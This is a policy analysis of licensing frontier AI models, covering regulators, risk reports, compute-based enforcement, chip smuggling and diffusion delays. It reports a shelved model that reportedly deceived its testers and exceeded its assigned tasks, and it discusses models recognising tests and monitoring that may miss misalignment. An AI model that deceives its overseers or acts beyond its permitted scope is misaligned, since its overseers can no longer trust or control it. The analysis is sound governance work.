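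The 950 approvals are weaker evidence for licensing frontier models than they look. Each device does a narrow job, such as detecting signs of a stroke on a brain scan. Most also reached the market because the manufacturer showed they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which is much easier than getting a new drug approved. A developer whose model has new abilities has no earlier model to compare it with, at least for the abilities that worry regulators most.

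A change plan would be hard to write for a frontier model too. The developer could list bug fixes and stronger filters in advance, but not the uses customers will find for the model or the ways they will modify it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator might want to approve what customers do as well. But customers often have less expertise and money for testing than the developer, and they can't see as much of the model.

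Speed is another problem. The FDA's median review time for drug applications was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications, although researchers thought the FDA might have saved the time by relying on less evidence. AI companies release models much faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two more GPT-6 models in September 2026 and planned another for October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A ten-month review of GPT-6 Astra that started on the day of its release would have lasted until July 2027.

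The EU's code deals with updates without having to define what counts as a new model. Each developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The developer must revise the report if it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds, and its most capable models generally need a new report at least every six months.

This is a sensible rule for reports, because the model can stay on sale while officials read them. A licensing law could copy it by letting each licence stand until the regulator objects. But then the developer would change an approved model on its own judgement, and the licence would constrain the developer much less after the first release.

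### Who would read the applications

Guha and colleagues worried about staff at least as much as about tests. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were going into government. A US Justice Department programme on AI and civil rights listed one attorney and had asked for 24 full-time staff. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

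Guha and colleagues point to a study in which health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation. More training and peer review made the inspectors more accurate and consistent. Officials judging AI models would probably disagree more at first because, unlike health inspectors, they would have no code to apply.

Regulators also have to follow up after approval. Drug companies often promise further studies in return for approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later. A regulator that approved AI models early and asked for more tests afterwards would need enough staff to make sure the tests happened.

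Another question is who should employ these people. Many American agencies already regulate AI within their own fields. The FDA covers medical devices, the Department of Transportation covers self-driving cars, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examines hiring software. Guha and colleagues argue that a new licensing agency would have to take over some of these powers or coordinate with everyone who holds them, which they call "a recipe for turf wars". They cite the Department of Homeland Security, created after the September 2001 attacks, as a warning. Many people, including some of its former officials, say it made coordination between agencies worse.

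Guha and colleagues are probably right about harms that come from particular uses. An official who knows employment law is better placed to judge hiring software than a general AI expert. But housing and transport officials have no special insight into whether a model deceives its testers, and it would be wasteful for each agency to test for this separately. Guha and colleagues themselves point out that no existing agency has authority over all AI systems. A central body could do the testing and leave decisions about particular uses to existing regulators, which would avoid at least some of the disputes over authority.

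Several governments have since set up bodies that could do the testing. The UK founded its institute in November 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. The US Congress gave its American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers and administrators and were responsible for much more than testing. The office also invited bids for a contract worth about €9 million to help with safety evaluations.

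The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. So the Stanford authors were too pessimistic about hiring, at least for a government willing to spend the money. The institute's two-year total is also similar to the number of models that Epoch AI expects to exceed California's threshold by the start of 2027.

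But the UK institute does not certify models as safe, and nobody needs its permission to release one. Testing also carries risks. The institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and the malicious code reached strangers, though the institute says no harm resulted. A licensing agency would have to run tests like this routinely. The US government did influence when some models came out in 2026. But in November, The Information reported that the government had refused to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders can't judge the standard.

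### Building standards by trial and error

Guha and colleagues did not think these gaps were permanent. They suggested that governments experiment with "regulatory sandboxes" before passing a licensing law. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision before releasing it widely, and both sides learn what can go wrong. Trials in financial technology had helped regulators write rules and improved their communication with companies. The Stanford group also thought that Anthropic's own 2023 policy could easily become a licensing scheme with audits. In it, the company committed not to deploy models that showed a potential for catastrophic misuse, and suggested that outsiders might check its testing at higher levels of danger.

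Carpenter and Ezell find support for this approach in the FDA's history. In 1906 the US government got the power to inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but it could not block new drugs before they went on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Each step depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics as well as on public crises.

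Standards can take decades to develop. Guha and colleagues give the example of fingerprints. US agencies began research on automated matching in 1967 and published a first standard in 1986, but American airports and visa offices did not start collecting all ten prints from travellers until 2008. International committees have been working on AI standards since 2017. Unlike fingerprints, AI changes quickly, so a standard could be out of date by the time a committee agrees on it. Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning from experience is a poor method for the most severe risks, since a catastrophe might be hard to recover from.

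The EU's AI Act has tested how quickly standards can appear. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use for hiring. Standards for these systems should be easier to write than standards for general-purpose models, because each system has a fixed task. Yet the European standards bodies fell behind. The EU has postponed the duties, most of which were due to start in August 2026, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The delay supports the Stanford authors' doubts about standards, but the lack of a fixed task can't explain it.

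New York City had similar trouble with its law requiring bias audits of hiring software. It twice delayed enforcement because so many people asked what an audit should contain. In its final rule of April 2023, the city chose measures such as the "impact ratio", which compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. Disagreements about the details continued, but auditors had measures they could calculate.

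The EU's code for general-purpose models gets around the missing standards by letting each developer write its own. A developer that signs has to define levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and explain which levels it considers acceptable. It must not release a model whose risks are unacceptable by those criteria. The AI Office receives the developer's reports but does not approve the model before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to the company.

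This resembles SOC 2, a cybersecurity certificate that Guha and colleagues discuss. An auditor checks that a company has strict internal controls and follows them, without imposing one technical standard on everyone. Guha and colleagues thought this kind of scheme would adapt better to new technology, but warned that industry can more easily capture standards that companies write themselves.

### A practice run with Anthropic's risk reports

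The closest thing to a licence application so far is probably the risk report that Anthropic now publishes. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it with a review by its own staff and another by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. These are trial schemes of roughly the kind that the Stanford authors wanted, except that no government runs them.

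The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) reads more like a legal argument than a set of test scores. Its eight claims include that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Evidence for the latter includes an alignment assessment and the company's experience with earlier models. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their capabilities could change suddenly as they get bigger.

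*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this case for METR in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

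Based on this review, a licensing agency would have had to refuse the model if the law required proof that it was safe, but could have approved it if the law required only that the risk was probably low. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" rarely specify which standard they would use, and the choice would matter at least as much as the quality of the tests. An approval based on a model's limited capabilities would also have to be temporary, because the next model will be more capable.

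The review also shows how much power an applicant can have over its judge. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact their review or veto its publication, whereas the FDA can reject a drug without the applicant's permission. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. Still, Guha and colleagues cite experiments in which environmental auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from public funds rather than by the company they inspected.

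METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI automates research and development. Its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

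Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic had written the threshold itself and had revised it since the previous risk report. So even with good access and a written criterion, it was not obvious when a model had met the threshold. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its companion assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, because publishing it might have helped competitors. A government agency with a duty of confidentiality could see such evidence, but the public would still have to trust the agency's judgment.

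### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar notes that people had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI gave up a valuable product because of its own test results.

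This is the best evidence against the claim that nobody can write release criteria for a model with no fixed task. Whether customers want to summarise contracts or write software, they need a model that follows instructions and doesn't deceive them. A regulator could require tests of these behaviours without knowing what anyone will use the model for. It could also avoid defining safety in absolute terms by requiring that a new model do no worse than one already on sale, much as the FDA does with most medical devices. Passing that comparison would be less reassuring if the new model were much more capable, since the same rate of deception could then do more damage.

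OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and set the passing standard, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a government could do the same or whether two regulators would agree. It is also easier to fail a model than to pass one. Testers who catch a model deceiving them have found a problem, but if they find no deception, the model may be honest, they may have missed something, or the model may have realised it was being tested. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, presumably after it had met the standard. Under a licensing law, an official would have had to decide which of these explanations applied to that model.

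## Finding developers who never apply

An official can only test a model, or refuse it a licence, if its developer applies. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in roughly four steps why they think a government could not stop those who don't:

1. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing law and train their models anyway.
2. The government therefore has to look for unlicensed training. One suggestion is that data centres report any customer who uses more than a set amount of computing, so that officials can investigate.
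3. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the cost of training a model with any given capability.
4. To keep that capability out of the wrong hands, officials must watch smaller and smaller customers, in more and more countries.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that enforcement would take "increasingly draconian surveillance measures and an unprecedented level of international cooperation". They add that the know-how is already widespread because several organisations have published their code and training methods.

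Their example is Falcon, one of the most capable open-weight language models of mid-2023. Its developer trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in 60 days. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost at under $1 million, which assumes a price near the bottom of the range they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour. At the top of that range, it would be about $2.3 million, though bulk buyers usually pay less. A government could easily fail to notice 384 chips, but a licence for frontier models would not have covered Falcon anyway. At the speed Heim and Koessler give for an A100, Falcon cannot have used more than about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold and under 1% of California's.

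The fourth step follows only if the law is meant to keep a fixed capability from spreading. If the law covers only the largest models of its time, governments can raise the threshold as training runs grow and stop trying to control older capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan called this version "perhaps" more feasible, but they think governments would still need "extraordinary powers" to enforce it unless every capable developer complied voluntarily. The extent of those powers depends on how hard it is to find a large training run.

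### What a monitor would look for

Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Suppose that 40% of this is useful work. In 90 days, one chip then performs

4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Dividing the size of a training run by this figure gives the number of chips it needs. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, which gives the power for the chips alone, without cooling or other equipment.

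| Training compute | H100 chips for 90 days | Servers, at eight chips each | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 40 | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 400 | 2 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 4,000 | 22 megawatts |

The largest of these runs are easier to find because the developer has to buy tens of thousands of chips or rent them for months, and the building needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling. Forty servers, by contrast, would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. The enforcement objection is therefore much stronger for small models than for frontier models.

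Outsiders can already find and measure large sites without the owner's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI based these estimates on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and what it knows about Huawei's chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one way to verify future agreements on AI.

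But a satellite image does not show what the chips are doing, which matters more as data centres grow. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. So Colossus 2 must have the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. At the speed assumed above, it could perform 10^26 operations in two and a half days. To find every run of that size, a regulator has to know what the big data centres are running as well as where they are.

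### Inspecting the chips

Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to control. Large-scale training needs thousands of them in one place, their owner can physically keep other people from using them, they can be counted, and only a few companies can carry out key steps in making them.

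The most detailed plan for using chips to enforce a rule on training came out in March 2023, before Altman's testimony. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that works in four stages:

- Software built into each chip copies part of the model from the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and keeps a digital fingerprint of the copy.
- The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
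- An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers and looks for signs of tampering. The developer then has to show which training run produced each fingerprint. It should be very hard to invent a false record that produces the same one.
- Governments track who owns each chip, so that nobody can build up a stock that inspectors do not know about.

Shavit wanted the developer to be able to prove all this without handing over its data or its model. A refusal to cooperate would count against the developer, as in a financial audit.

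Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a training run uses a share q of all chips, the chance that a random sample of s chips misses the run is (1 − q)^s. For a 90% chance of catching it, s must be about 2.3/q. If there were ten million chips in the world, a 90% chance of catching a run on 32,000 of them would take about 720 checks, and a run on 320 would take about 72,000.

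Shavit's own calculation is more demanding because a chip may not have stored a fingerprint recently. It assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year, which would take 232 people if each checked 1,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

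This is a modest staff for a worldwide system, and the assumption about the number of chips has held up fairly well. Shavit's ten million fast chips equal 30 million H100s, while Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025. The stock has grown since, and more chips require more checks, so a regulator would have to hire more inspectors or raise the threshold. Lowering the threshold would greatly increase the number of checks. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need 60 checks a year to catch runs slightly above 10^26 FLOP, but 24,300 to catch runs the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

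Shavit presented the plan as a design with unsolved problems. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find them. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish this work from AI training. Until someone found one, some chips would have to be exempt.

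The system is also designed for a developer that wants to appear to comply. It could expose a company that lies about its training runs, but it cannot make a government admit inspectors. It also cannot help once copies of an illegal model are circulating, because people can run them on consumer hardware. Shavit thought enforcing rules on people's personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". This is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's view of small models, but Shavit disagrees with them about how much a government can achieve by monitoring only the large ones.

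### Known companies at home

A national regulator could start with much less than Shavit's system, because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also estimates that 72% of the capacity added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10% in China.

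So the US government could learn about most of the world's large training runs by requiring reports from companies it already knows. It would not need extraordinary powers, since Biden's 2023 order already required such reports from developers. But at the end of 2025, the other 29% of computing was equivalent to more than six million H100s, enough for about 200 clusters of 32,000. A reporting rule would have to cover many smaller cloud companies too.

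Several of the five also rent computing to others, which is why Microsoft wanted data-centre operators to verify their customers. Guha and colleagues point out that such checks could become harder as models need less computing. A cloud company can investigate the few customers who rent 32,000 chips for three months, but far more customers rent 320, most of them for harmless purposes.

A regulator may not enforce its rules even when it knows whom to watch. Guha and colleagues cite a study of American clinical trials, whose sponsors must report their results to a federal database. Almost 55% of the trials in the sample had broken the reporting rules. Officials could impose penalties of thousands of dollars a day but had avoided doing so. Drug companies are easy to find, so the failure had little to do with detection.

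A licensing law could be useful even if some developers broke it. One reply to Kapoor and Narayanan in 2023 compared models with opiates. Legal barriers in the United States have reduced the number of people who obtain opiates legally, and probably total use, although they have driven many people to buy the drugs illegally. A licensing law would similarly shrink the group of people training large models, and a larger share of those who remained would be breaking the law. That should help investigators, who could act against an unlicensed cluster without proving what its owner planned to do with the model. However, the reply conceded that computing might be no easier to control than opiates if better algorithms greatly reduced the amount developers need.

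An unlicensed frontier developer is more likely to be a foreign government, or a foreign company operating openly under its own country's laws, than a criminal gang. A gang is unlikely to assemble 32,000 chips when it could download or steal someone else's model.

### Smuggled chips

Guha and colleagues thought unlicensed development outside the United States would be particularly hard to prevent, even if American allies adopted similar laws. They compared licensing with export controls. Governments had struggled to track software exports, so they controlled hardware instead, and companies then changed their products to avoid the controls. After the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed slower chips that fell below the limit. The US tightened the rules a year later.

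Since then, smugglers have become a bigger problem than redesigned chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and never knowingly diverted chips. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer".

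The number of chips involved is much less clear. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected the public allegations and found that they added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Most remain unproven. The Hao Global case is among the firmer ones, with a plea deal indicating that 1,776 H100s reached China. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China.

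The case against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspectors had catalogued about 86,000. Huang told the senators that Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and that Nvidia stopped selling to it. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating.

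Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It assumes that journalists and officials have missed most of the smuggling. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, but thought the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Trade records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

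Chip smuggling weakens any plan that depends on knowing where every chip is. If Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, 5% of the smuggled chips would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, provided someone gathered them in one data centre. Many of the known sellers deal in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, but the largest alleged schemes involve tens of thousands. Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, that would add controls on chip exports.

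Chip smuggling is weaker evidence that an American company could hide from an American licensing agency. The smugglers had to get chips across a border to buyers in a country where reselling them is legal. A company secretly training a frontier model in the United States would have to hide its purchases, power use and staff from a government that can search its premises. The smuggling does show that an American licence could not stop a Chinese developer, as Guha and colleagues predicted.

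### Rented chips

A Chinese company can rent time on chips in another country instead of smuggling them. US export controls generally permit this, with some restrictions on uses and customers. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates don't include this rented computing.

Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, but less is known about this. Carnegie thinks they prefer to rent in other countries because American agencies have more power to gather intelligence inside the United States.

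The Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Even if these chips were only as fast as H100s, they could perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, and Blackwells are considerably faster. So the deal could probably have supported a training run around the EU's threshold.

Renting is easier to police than smuggling because the chips stay in a known building and the operator has a contract with the customer. The obstacle has been mostly legal and political. The US Commerce Department can attach conditions to its export licences that limit whom a foreign data centre serves, but Carnegie writes that the department has not historically used this power, and suggests that officials did not see remote access as an imminent threat. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted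 369 to 22 for a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing. Senators were still worried about the problem in December, when the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

A licensing agency could use the same power to require foreign data centres that buy American chips to report large training runs, or to refuse customers without a licence. This would extend the law well beyond American territory without requiring other governments to pass their own. It would work only while those data centres needed American chips. They probably will for some time, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Chips that operators already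 own would be harder to cover, because a condition on the next sale matters only to an operator that wants to buy more.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to enforcement in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took the IAEA, an international treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because bombs are hard to build without enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, that its main techniques are well known, and that rivals, especially governments, can match the best models within months.

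This goes too far as a claim about training. The need for tens of thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make, is a physical bottleneck. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are also sceptical of the nuclear comparison, but they accept that both technologies need scarce physical inputs. They think governments could limit who builds the most advanced models by controlling chips.

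Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about what happens after training is stronger. People can copy a finished model without training it again, whereas every additional bomb needs more uranium. They therefore consider export controls on chips a modest and reasonable way to keep a national lead, but a poor way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading widely. To prevent that spread, they argue, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to companies' models. The number of chips used in a training run doesn't show whether a government could enforce those restrictions.

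Inspectors would also have a harder job with AI because the same model can be useful and dangerous. Shavit found the nuclear case encouraging here. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, yet inspections have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine. Klyman and Piliero reply, in effect, that nuclear inspectors can check for a clear distinction. A country can run a power station without making bomb-grade material, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries built around that distinction. No such distinction exists for a model that can help a chemist design either a medicine or a nerve agent. An inspector could confirm how much computing went into the model, or whether the developer had a licence, but would still need the capability tests to judge the danger.

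Klyman and Piliero suggest a less ambitious alternative to a worldwide licence, in which the United States and China would notify each other before starting large training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other similar warnings before dangerous naval manoeuvres under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Neither country would need the other's permission, and satellite images could give each some idea of whether the other had the data centres to do more than it admitted.

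## How long a licence could delay the spread of a capability

Even if a government could find and stop every large unlicensed training run, its control would weaken over time, because falling costs would let more groups reproduce an old model in a run too small to notice. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expected a licence for the most powerful models to "at most, buy a few years of time". They did not show a calculation, but researchers have since estimated most of the numbers needed for one.

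### The Falcon example

Kapoor and Narayanan's example of cheap training was Falcon, whose 384 chips ran for 60 days:

384 × 60 × 24 = 552,960 chip-hours

This would have cost $0.8 million at the lowest price they quote. Their estimate of under $1 million holds at any price below about $1.81 per chip-hour, which a bulk buyer might well get.

The bigger problem is that Falcon was far from the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and that training GPT-4, released a couple of months earlier, took almost 90 times as much. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 126 and Falcon 104. By comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart, differ by 8 points. So in 2023 about a million dollars bought a model far weaker than the ones most proposals would have licensed. The length of the delay depends on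 how soon the same money could buy a model as good as GPT-4.

### Calculating the delay

Let C0 be what the first developer spends on computing to reach some capability, B the most that the groups a government wants to exclude can spend, and g the factor by which the cost of that capability falls each year. After t years the cost is C0/g^t. The excluded groups can afford it once this has fallen to B, which happens when

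t = ln(C0/B) / ln(g)

If the first developer spends $50 million and the excluded groups have $1 million, the cost has to fall 50-fold before those groups can afford the same capability. With costs falling by a factor of 3 each year, that takes about 3.6 years.

At that rate, a tenfold change in either budget changes the delay by 2.1 years. If the excluded groups could spend $10 million, they would wait only a year and a half. If the capability first appeared in a billion-dollar training run, groups with $1 million would wait 6.3 years. The second case is becoming more relevant as frontier models get more expensive to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing by a factor of about 5 a year.

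The formula gives an upper limit on how long a licence could delay groups too small for officials to find, because it includes delay that would happen without a licence. A group whose only option is to train the model itself has to wait until it can afford to, whether or not the law requires a licence. A licence adds to that delay by closing off faster routes, such as downloading an equivalent model from a richer developer.

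### How fast training costs fall

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that training an image-recognition model to a given standard became "44 times cheaper" between 2012 and 2019. That is a factor of about 1.7 a year, and at that rate a 50-fold fall in cost would take about 7 years. By their figure, a licence could delay the spread of a capability for rather longer than they suggested.

But the 44-fold figure measures computing, and they treated it as money. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports the same figure. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of newer models until each was as accurate as AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012. The most efficient one needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, mainly because it learned from fewer passes through the training images. Chips also got cheaper, and Hernandez and Brown put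 the hardware gain over the same period at 11-fold, so the cost in money fell by a factor of roughly 480, or 2.4 a year. At that rate, a 50-fold fall would take 4.4 years, which is closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan claimed.

Some costs fell much faster. Hernandez and Brown describe a competition in which entrants cut the price of training a more accurate image model from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, partly by using cheaper cloud services and wasting less of each chip's capacity. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example from language models. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could get the same performance for a tenth of the price, which works out to a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

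The most widely used estimate of efficiency gains in training language models is based on 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (95% range 1.8 to 6.3). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds this factor to 3 and puts the yearly improvement in hardware at the same cost at a factor of 1.3. Together, these make training to a given performance 3.9 times cheaper each year.

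These estimates cover pre-training, the main training run, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They miss most of the progress in later steps, such as teaching a model to reason at length. Studies that compare finished models find faster falls, but with much more uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median fall of about 10-fold a year, but individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper describes its method as "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, also gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

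*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, an analysis from December 2025, gives the highest estimate. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less computing than any before them, and measures how fast the requirement fell. The result is a 16-fold or 60-fold fall per year, depending on how the author averages the levels. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold fall over the next year.

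One critic replied that the method can't be reliable when its detailed results range from about 1 to more than 19,000. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less computing for training partly because they use more to answer each question. Even so, the critic predicted that the computing needed to match one DeepSeek model's score would fall about 13-fold in a year. The two sides disagreed about the method and about how much of such a fall is real progress, but both thought that a threefold yearly fall was too low an estimate for developers who are catching up.

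The choice of g makes a large difference to the delay:

| Yearly fall | Basis | Years for a 50-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Computing for image recognition, 2012–2019 | 7.2 |
| 2.4 | The same, with cheaper hardware | 4.4 |
| 3 | Computing for language models, pre-training only | 3.6 |
| 3.9 | The same, with cheaper hardware | 2.9 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess for computing, including later training | 1.7 |
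| 20 | Expectation in the catch-up analysis | 1.3 |

Epoch AI's 80% interval gives a delay of 1 to 5.6 years. "A few years" was a reasonable guess in 2023, but the newer estimates suggest that a 50-fold fall would more likely take one or two years.

### Whether small developers share the savings

The formula assumes that the excluded groups benefit from new methods as much as the leading companies do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from a small model, separately and together, and measured how much more computing it needed. These innovations explained a gain of less than 10-fold, and adding others from the literature brought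 the total to less than 100-fold.

They attribute most of the remaining gain to innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. They conclude that progress has favoured developers with more computing power.

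A 100-fold gain over eleven years works out to only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 50-fold fall would take more than nine years.

This is little comfort to a licensing agency, because the groups it worries about could train much larger models than those in the experiments. According to Epoch AI, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate their results across five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $1 million buys more than 10^24 FLOP, which is well within the range where the same extrapolation predicts the large gains. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the recent progress comes from better training data, which the experiments did not test.

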